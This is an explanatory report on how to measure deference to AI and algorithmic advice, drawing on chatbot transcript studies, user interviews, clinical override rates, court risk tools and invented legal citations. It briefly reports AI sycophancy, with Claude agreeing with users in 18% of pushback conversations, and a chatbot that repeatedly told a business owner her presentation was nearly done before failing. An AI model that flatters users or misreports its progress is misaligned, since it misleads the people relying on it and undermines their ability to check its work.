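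*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a comparable study of another company's product, though it uses different measures. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the increase was most noticeable after the release of GPT-4o.

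This large increase may reflect more suggestions from ChatGPT as well as more deference from users. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and passed one up in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of suggestions. If that rate never changed and each choice was independent, a conversation with one suggestion would have a 43% chance of including at least one that the user followed, and a conversation with three would have a chance of about 81%. The share of suggestions that users follow each year would be a better indicator, though it would still include choices that are hardly deference, such as accepting an offer to put an answer in a table. The study has the great advantage of following individuals for almost two years on average, but all of them were regular users with at least 100 conversations.

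*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), which followed the same people for a month, reports that their agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week 4. Nearly all of the increase came in the first two weeks. Independent thinking did not measurably change, and participants questioned the AI slightly more by the end. The conversations made people's beliefs more accurate, so some of the extra agreement was probably warranted.

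Other researchers count how often users question an answer, which is the opposite of deference. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a million conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% of which sought personal guidance. Users pushed back in 21% of the guidance conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not, so in some of the conversations with pushback, the AI may have been deferring to the user.

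A falling rate of pushback could be a useful warning sign, but the rate also depends on what the AI writes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of when users check or challenge answers, found that users seeking technical help were relatively more likely to do both when the reply contained a web address (ratios of 1.62 for checking and 1.43 for challenging). The rate of pushback, like the rate of clicks on sources, may therefore change with the number of links a chatbot provides. Transcripts also leave out much of the checking users do elsewhere. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional, but others may have had one without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

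### How daily users see it

Interviews can supply some of what transcripts leave out. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, mainly daily chatbot users. Most mainly used ChatGPT. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded examples of their use, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the work.

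Participants most often reported that AI had increased their agency, or their ability to act and shape their own lives. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing better with other people. These gains mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using AI. A medical student said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," after receiving a made-up figure in investment advice.

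This supports the evidence from surveys and experiments that stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour. If people keep using a chatbot because it makes them feel capable, their use may spread to more of their lives while trust surveys show no change. But continued use after an error is not in itself deference, as the business owner noticed the failure and did the work without the chatbot.

Beacock and colleagues did find more deference among people with little confidence in their own judgment. One woman revised emails over and over because she believed whatever ChatGPT wrote was "so much better than what I can do". More confident users were quicker to abandon a chatbot that was failing. People with unpredictable lives and little support used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Similar people would probably be rated as vulnerable in the Claude study, so a rise in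 its vulnerability scores might mean that more people with few alternatives are finding help they value.

Many participants were nevertheless uneasy. One data analyst had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The researchers warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a loss of skills people will need later. The participants may also view AI more favorably than the general public does, because people who tried chatbots and gave up could not qualify as daily users.

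The same person could look very different in the two studies. One participant, whom the researchers call Angela, used a chatbot as her adviser and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If she had asked it what to do at each step, the Claude classifiers might have rated her conversations as severe, even though she felt she had gained control over her life. Neither a transcript nor an interview shows whether she would have decided differently alone, or whether her decisions were good. Anthropic proposes following up with people after they receive guidance. Later regret would be evidence that they had deferred too much, but continued satisfaction would be harder to interpret, since users who had adopted false beliefs were also satisfied.

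## Override rates in medical decision support

Hospital software often records both the computer's recommendation and what the clinician did next, so a hospital can calculate an override rate. Chatbot transcripts usually lack this information because they end before the user acts on the answer. The override rate depends on clinicians' deference, the quality of the recommendations, and what the software counts as an override.

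### What counts as an override

Drug alerts are the clearest case of overrides. A doctor orders a drug, a warning appears that the drug may harm the patient's kidneys, and the doctor dismisses the warning and keeps the order. Because an alert appears only when the order conflicts with the system's rules or predictions, every alert marks a disagreement, and the original order records the doctor's first judgment.

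Risk scores are harder to classify. A 30% chance of sepsis is not a recommendation, so the hospital has to decide which scores require a response and how quickly. A doctor who examines the patient and decides to wait has overridden the score, but the records may look the same for a doctor who never saw the score.

Image-reading AI gives a result for every scan, including the many that the clinician would have read the same way without it. For these tools, an override is a final reading that differs from the AI's. With a chatbot, there may be no override to count. A doctor who asks for possible diagnoses might get six and pursue only one, and the hospital's records may not show that she asked.

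Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they have different denominators. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, disagrees with the AI on 100 of them and keeps her own view on 60 of those. She has overridden 6% of all the AI's readings but 60% of the ones she disagreed with. Override rates for drug alerts are only of the second kind. A doctor who clicks past 60% of drug alerts could therefore be just as willing to defer as a radiologist with an override rate of 6%.

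### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Older alert systems follow fixed rules, such as warning whenever a doctor prescribes two particular drugs together. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

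Many of the alerts were irrelevant. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, a rule-based system made an average of 4.8 remarks per patient. 85% of these required no action, so a doctor who responded perfectly would have overridden 85% of them.

Frequent irrelevant warnings cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop reading warnings carefully and dismiss useful ones too. Alert fatigue raises the override rate and deferring to every alert lowers it, although in both cases clinicians have stopped checking the alerts.

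Machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past patient records instead of following hand-written rules, seem to have lower override rates. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and gives a range of 12% to 38% for the four that documented overrides. This range deserves little weight because the review says elsewhere that only one study reported an override rate, and because most of the 50 studies tested AI on old records. The review also covers many kinds of prediction, from sepsis to antibiotic resistance, so its range is not directly comparable with one for drug alerts.

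Liu and colleagues describe MedGuard, a machine-learning system that 44 physicians used in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital in 2023. MedGuard compares each prescribed drug with the patient's recorded diagnoses and raises an alert when none of them seems to justify it. It flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, or 2.28%. Physicians accepted at least one recommendation on 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions, an override rate of about 43%. But one prescription could carry several recommendations, and physicians accepted 46.42% of the individual recommendations, an override rate of about 54%. The 43% rate is just below the range for rule-based alerts, and the 54% rate is within it.

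Accepting a MedGuard recommendation often involved little deference. The system suggests a diagnosis that would explain a prescribed drug, and the physician can accept by adding it to the patient's record. For example, it flagged amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, when the record did not mention high blood pressure. In all 92 cases where physicians accepted this suggestion, they added the diagnosis. They probably already knew it and had forgotten to enter it, so the AI's judgment did not replace theirs.

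An earlier two-year study of MedGuard used a looser definition, counting an alert as accepted even if the physician only acknowledged it. Physicians accepted 48.88% of alerts, but only 28.08% of those accepted, or about 14% of all alerts, led to a changed prescription. The override rate is therefore about 51% if an override means declining the alert, or about 86% if it means leaving the prescription unchanged.

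### How much depends on the quality of the alerts

Alert quality probably explains most of the difference between systems with high and low override rates, although the exact share cannot be determined from these studies. The best evidence comes from comparing specialties that used the same software, MedGuard, at the same hospital. Physicians accepted its recommendations on 96.59% of flagged prescriptions in ophthalmology, 24.74% in psychiatry, and none in rheumatology or surgery.

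Liu and colleagues trace many of the low rates to suggestions that did not fit how specialists use a drug. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomachs of patients taking steroids, but MedGuard suggested reflux or ulcers as the diagnosis. Surgeons prescribed colchicine for inflammation after an operation, but MedGuard suggested gout. These mismatches are a more plausible explanation than eye doctors being far more deferential than surgeons.

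A fairer comparison of rule-based and machine-learning alerts would give both kinds to the same doctors at random. Liu and colleagues had no control group, and their affiliations include AESOP Technology, which makes MedGuard.

In *Antimicrobial stewardship prospective audit and feedback*, a study of hospitalized cancer patients, doctors accepted 57.8% of antibiotic recommendations from a team of human specialists within 24 hours and 69.1% within 72 hours. MedGuard's 56.55% is therefore not in itself a sign of unusual deference to a machine. The antibiotic figures also show that an acceptance rate depends on how long the hospital waits before counting.

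### Changes in acceptance over time

During MedGuard's first year, the share of flagged prescriptions for which physicians accepted a recommendation fell from 72% to 51%. Liu and colleagues propose that physicians may have learned to record the diagnoses MedGuard checks for, so the obvious omissions disappeared and the remaining alerts were more debatable. The decline therefore may not mean that physicians became less deferential.

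MedGuard's expansion from 14 departments to others between March and September could also have contributed to the fall. If the original departments had kept accepting 72% of alerts and the new ones accepted 30%, the average would have fallen to 51% once the new departments produced half the alerts. Surgery, one of the new departments, accepted none. But paediatrics, which joined in August, accepted 81.90%, so not every new department lowered the average. Following the original 14 departments separately would show how much of the fall came from the expansion.

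*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 studies of hospital systems, from immediately after launch to 18 years later. It groups the factors that helped or hindered acceptance by how long the system had been running. It does not track acceptance rates, so it cannot show whether clinicians override the systems more or less often over time.

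The factors change with time. In the first six months, clinicians' main concerns included opaque systems, a lack of instructions and lost time. Between seven and twelve months, more of them had the skills to use the system, and they began to doubt the accuracy of the data behind its recommendations. Studies from two to five years after launch often describe clinicians combining recommendations with their own judgment and rejecting those that did not fit. Newton and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps clinicians recognise a system's limits. If so, blind deference should decrease over time.

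After the first year, studies rarely mentioned a system's effects, good or bad. Newton and colleagues suggest that this may be because a routine system "disappears from view", but they add that researchers may have stopped looking for long-term effects. If clinicians do stop noticing a system, they may also stop checking it.

The review is weak evidence for either view because it mostly compares different systems at different ages. Only five papers reported results from more than one period, and only 17 studies took place more than two years after launch. Hospitals may have switched off the systems that clinicians disliked most, which would make the remaining ones look better accepted. Most of the studies also relied on what clinicians said in surveys and interviews, and only 13 examined systems based purely on AI or machine learning. The review excluded another 196 papers because they didn't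 report how long after launch the researchers collected their data.

### Comparing first and final diagnoses

Data on ear disease show how much more a hospital can learn if it knows what clinicians thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians in South Korea to classify 100 images as showing one of two main ear diseases or neither. Three months later, the clinicians classified the same images in a different order, with the AI's diagnosis on the screen.

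The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. The final diagnosis matched the AI's in 395 of these (79.2%) and differed in the other 104 (20.8%).

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| First diagnoses that differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
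| Disagreements that ended with the AI's diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct final diagnoses after rejecting the AI's | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis most often, but they were wrong more often than right when they did, and their final accuracy was lower than the senior residents'. The AI alone was right on 95% of the images, so each group would have done better by always accepting its answer. On these images, the professors' higher override rate was not a sign of better oversight. With only three professors, though, individual differences could explain the result.

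Of the AI diagnoses that clinicians accepted, 95.9% were correct. Overreliance could appear only in the 65 readings of the five images that the AI got wrong. The published counts imply that clinicians were right at first in 41 to 46 of these readings and gave up the right answer in 13 of those, or roughly 30%. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer about 85% of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, although five images are too few for a firm estimate.

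The AI did not cause all of the switching. Clinicians also changed 33 correct diagnoses that matched the AI's, which Yi and colleagues attribute to natural variation between readings. The clinicians may also have learned something during the three months. Asking for the second diagnosis immediately would avoid both problems, but people may then defend the answer they have just given.

The median reading took three seconds in both sessions, so clinicians seem to have spent almost no extra time weighing the AI's diagnosis. The researchers left out images of healthy ears and images on which two experts disagreed, so the acceptance rates may not apply in an ordinary clinic.

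### Experiments with faulty advice

Researchers can measure overreliance more precisely by deliberately making some of the advice wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

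Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones compared with having no AI. Wrong advice can still be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

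Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so usage rates alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

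In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a language model's natural errors rather than inserting errors themselves. They first recorded the answers of 46 physicians, each working alone on 16 dermatology questions. The physicians then saw the model's answers with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

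The physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Across both kinds of case, they overrode the model 42% of the time. In about two thirds of those overrides, the physicians rejected a correct answer.

The source passages seemed to affect how physicians handled the model's errors. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have judged its passages more generously. If the effect is real, a supplier could lower the override rate by adding citations to its product, without clinicians becoming any more willing to defer.

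Other kinds of explanation have also failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

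### Resistance to AI advice

A British study of antibiotic prescribing found more resistance to wrong advice. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether 12 fictional patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They had the usual information for every case and an AI's recommendation for some. Most decisions were similar with and without the AI, and clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice.

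*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, describes this as a challenge to concerns about automation bias. However, the study also found signs of influence. In one case where both the AI and a separate guideline-based tool recommended against switching, most clinicians without the recommendations chose to switch the patient, while most of those with them chose not to. Clinicians were also less likely to switch patients across all 12 cases when they had the AI. Yet half of them denied that it had changed their decisions, according to the trade-press report *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*.

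According to the trade-press report, clinicians often kept their original decision when the AI was wrong. But the analysis covered 504 decisions, one for each clinician on each case, so it cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. The evidence that clinicians resisted wrong AI advice seems to come from comparing those who had the AI with others who did not.

Several differences could explain why these clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the physicians in Pakistan. They had familiar guidance alongside the AI's recommendation, faced a yes-or-no choice instead of an open-ended diagnosis, and regularly dealt with antibiotic prescribing. The AI's explanations probably contributed little to their resistance, because the clinicians opened them in only 9% of the cases where they were available.

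Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without access. The physicians may have disregarded good answers, or they may have been less skilled than the researchers at questioning the model. Accepting more of the model's answers might have improved their diagnoses, provided that they did not also accept more of its errors.

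Most of the randomised trials use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a real consultation, physicians have to gather information while the AI makes suggestions, and they may be tired or short of time. The trials show that clinicians can be misled, but not how often this happens on a hospital ward.

### What a hospital would need to log

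An override rate tracks deference only if the hospital knows what the clinician would have done alone, whether the clinician checked the recommendation and whether the recommendation was right. For each decision, or for a random sample, it would need to log:

- the clinician's own judgment before the AI's output appears
- the AI's recommendation, the version of the software, and any explanation or sources on the screen
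- the final decision, and whether the patient's treatment changed
- whether the clinician opened the scan, the patient's notes or a cited source before deciding
- the correct answer, as far as anyone can establish it later
- the clinician's department and seniority, and the type of case

We need a record of what doctors checked to distinguish deference from other kinds of reliance. Software can record that a doctor opened a scan, but not whether she looked at it carefully.

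Drug-alert systems already record the doctor's first judgment, because the doctor writes the order before the alert appears. For image readings, the software could hide the AI's result until the clinician enters a provisional reading. This takes extra time, so a hospital might do it for only one case in 20. Showing the AI's result second need not remove its benefit. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which diagnoses improved both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second.

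The hospital would have to investigate some accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, to catch errors that clinicians shared with the AI. Experts who do not know what the AI recommended could review a random sample of these cases, or the hospital could wait for a biopsy or other later evidence.

The hospital could use these records to calculate how often clinicians abandon a correct judgment to follow wrong advice, and how often they accept a recommendation without opening the evidence. It should compare the same departments and similar cases from year to year, and note when the supplier changes the software. If clinicians abandoned correct judgments more often and opened the evidence less often, while the AI's errors were no harder to spot, the hospital would have good reason to think unwarranted deference was growing.

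The useful cases are rare, however. In the ear study, the clinician was right at first and the AI wrong in only about 3% of readings. At that rate, a hospital would need about 6,000 readings with a confirmed diagnosis to collect 200 such cases, and more if the AI improved. Hospitals that use the same product could pool their records or plant known errors among the recommendations.

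## Departures from algorithmic advice in courts, policing and legal work

Some American courts have kept better records of algorithmic advice than most hospitals. For more than twenty years, Virginia has recorded both what a risk tool recommended for an offender and what sentence the offender received. The older tools are simple checklists, far cruder than modern AI, but the records show how officials have responded to them over many years. The number of legal filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot is a newer possible sign of deference.

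### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial or must first post money as bail. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, adds up points on a checklist and phones the judge. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. A pending case added seven points. Misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address added two each. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. A felony conviction raised that score to 14, which counted as high risk. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the points.

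A risk level becomes a recommendation only when a rule assigns an action to it, and a departure is a decision that differs from that action. Kentucky had no such rule until June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how risk was scored.

The score below which a state recommends release without money bail affects how often its judges appear to depart from the recommendation. About 90% of Kentucky's cases fell below the new threshold of 14, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a threshold of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. Departures would then have been rarer from the start, even though the judges' opinion of the score would have been no higher.

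### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Albright studied about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, comparing low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges granted release without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Measured against the new rule, departures fell from 69% to about 54% of these cases.

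The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change might have come from judges learning the level for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% in relative terms among cases near the cutoff. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, so the score added almost no information.

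Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money bail. If the judge weighs the blame for misconduct at 10 and a needless detention at 3, the expected loss is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame, so that its weight falls from 10 to 7, the expected loss from release drops to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

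The evidence fits this account but does not rule out another. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of deference to lawmakers. Under either explanation, departures fell without any growth in trust in the score.

Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed Kentucky for longer and found that the law's effects faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Kentucky replaced its checklist in July 2013, so her later data cover a different tool.

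### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk checklist for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom its sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. The designers set the cut-off to identify the quarter least likely to be convicted of a new felony. For anyone who scores below it, a ticked box on the front sheet recommends an alternative such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges departed from this recommendation in 56% of cases.

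Even the 44% overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have spared many of these people jail or prison anyway. To isolate the effect of the box, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with nearly identical offenders just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Stevenson and Doleac repeated this comparison for later years. The gap at the cut-off was widest in the tool's first two years, smaller in the next overlapping two-year period, and mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted from jail or prison fell more gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The gap is the better indicator of reliance because it compares similar people at the same time. The diversion rate can also change with the mix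 of offenders, and its earliest figures come from a pilot that used a somewhat different checklist.

Both measures point to declining reliance. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or that judges tried it and found it unhelpful. Together with Kentucky's record, the decline is evidence against assuming that officials defer more as they get used to a system. However, these checklists hardly improved over the period, whereas chatbots have improved a great deal.

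Departures in Virginia often reflected disagreement about what a sentence is for, so a judge could fully trust the risk prediction and still depart. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score to test whether judges departed because they had spotted dangers or strengths that the official tool missed, and found no sign that they had.

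The departure rate also leaves out cases in which nobody filled in the checklist. About 30% of offenders who appeared eligible had no score. Some of this gap comes from limits in the data, but Virginia officials reported that courts were less likely to use the tool when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

Statewide averages hide large differences between judges. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% relied primarily on experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." A state's average departure rate could therefore change simply because some judges retire. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on judges' resistance to such tools, criticises studies that assume, without evidence, that judges rely on them uncritically.

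### Withholding the score at random

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk score (Imai et al., 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate framework turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, modify or ignore.

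Showing the judge the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, so a high rate of agreement would have been weak evidence of reliance, as it was for the radiologists reading knee scans. However, the study covers only one judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations to explore how the experiment's estimates could change if several judges with different habits made the decisions.

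Withholding the score can also help show whether departures improve decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a similar trial in Utah to compare decisions by judges alone, by judges who see the score, and by the score alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions without a randomised trial and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges would probably have predicted misconduct better if they had overridden it less, so a falling departure rate in that court could have been an improvement, provided that the other 10% kept overriding.

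### Systems whose users rarely depart

In Spain, by contrast, officials rarely depart from the advice of two risk-assessment systems. Police across the country use VioGén in domestic violence cases. An officer answers a set of questions, and the software assigns a risk level that determines the victim's protective measures. Eticas, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the level the software assigned in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and the estimate informs decisions about leave and parole. Staff disagreement with the estimate is usually reported as about 3%.

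Neither rate shows what the officers or prison staff would have concluded unaided, so high acceptance may not mean strong deference. Officers also supply VioGén's inputs. An officer who thinks a victim is in serious danger can answer the doubtful questions accordingly and then accept a score that already reflects that judgment. Officers are also allowed to raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. If an officer thinks the level is too high, the log will still show acceptance.

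### How rules change the rate

Departure rates seem to fall as departing becomes harder.

| Decision | What counts as a departure | Departure rate | What it takes to depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, 2011–2013 | Requiring money despite a low or moderate risk level | About 54% | A few words to the officer on the phone |
| Virginia's diversion recommendation | Not diverting an offender whom the tool marked as low-risk | 56% | Nothing, if the sentence fits the ordinary guidelines |
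| Virginia's sentencing guidelines, 2025 | A sentence outside the recommended range | 18.6% | A written reason |
| VioGén | Changing the automatic risk level | About 5% | The officer can only raise it |

The two Virginia rates come from the same courts. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) found that 81.4% of sentences agreed with the guidelines in the year to June 2025. Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guideline range, but they don't have to explain jailing someone whom the risk tool marked for diversion if the term falls within that range. The commission counts such cases as agreement, which helps explain how reliance on the risk tool could fade while official agreement stayed near 80%.

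Paperwork cannot explain the whole difference between 18.6% and 56%. The guideline ranges are broad and reflect past sentencing, so many sentences would fall inside them anyway. Plea agreements are also among the most common reasons for departing in either direction, so some departures reflect a deal between lawyers more than the judge's opinion of the guidelines.

A change in Virginia's definitions is a clearer example. Since July 2021, if a judge finds that an offender showed remorse, accepted responsibility or gave substantial help, the bottom of the recommended range drops, often to zero. Judges applied this provision in 17.8% of cases in the latest year. In just over half of those, or roughly 9% of all cases, a sentence that would have counted as a lenient departure counted as agreement instead. If judges had given the same sentences without the provision, the agreement rate would have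 been about 72%. The commission reports that agreement has stayed around 80% for over a decade, but part of that stability may come from the wider ranges.

Fear of blame can raise or lower the rate at which people depart from algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the election, so the shift probably reflects fear of blame.

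In Virginia, a separate tool for sex offenders authorised longer sentences for those with high scores but did not provide for shorter ones. Sentences for rape still fell by about 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, as several judges had suggested to them. Removing a recommendation may have the opposite effect. Albright cites a study by Hausman (2024) in which US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release, although its predictions changed at the same time.

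An organisation that tracks override rates should log its rules as carefully as its decisions. If it starts to require a written reason, makes the system's answer the default or changes what counts as agreement, it should treat the override rates before and after the change as separate series. It could also introduce the new rule in randomly chosen offices first, which would show how much of any change in the override rate the rule had caused.

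### Generative AI in legal work

Lawyers who use chatbots leave no comparable record. A lawyer may ask for relevant cases, discard half of them and rewrite the rest, and no court will know which suggestions the lawyer rejected. Most of the available figures therefore measure use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. In a survey of summer associates, the students American law firms hire for the summer, 96% used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure can hardly rise further, even if the associates check less and less of what they get.

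Lawyers who use specialised research tools still have errors to catch. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Judges and their staff use generative AI too. In October 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate told the Senate that staff had used AI tools to draft orders the judges later withdrew because of errors. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that by September 2026, federal judges were warning against blind reliance on AI.

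Courts have responded mainly by reminding lawyers of their duty to check. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Such rules may lead lawyers to check more even if they trust AI as much as ever, just as Virginia's paperwork may discourage judges who doubt the guidelines from departing from them.

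### Invented citations as a sign of unchecked reliance

The best-known sign that lawyers are not checking AI output is a citation to a nonexistent case. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has counted such incidents since April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was not confirmed.

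Invented citations are a useful indicator because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case. They are about as easy to catch in 2026 as they were in 2023, while most other AI errors become harder to spot as models improve. A lawyer who files an invented case has almost certainly not read it, and citing an AI-supplied case without reading it comes close to the definition of deference.

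The fit is weaker for people without lawyers, who, according to Hicks, account for most of the recorded cases. Someone fighting a dismissal alone may not know how to look up a precedent or judge whether it applies. They rely on the AI, but often have no judgment of their own for it to replace. Separate counts for lawyers and for people representing themselves would therefore be more informative than the total.

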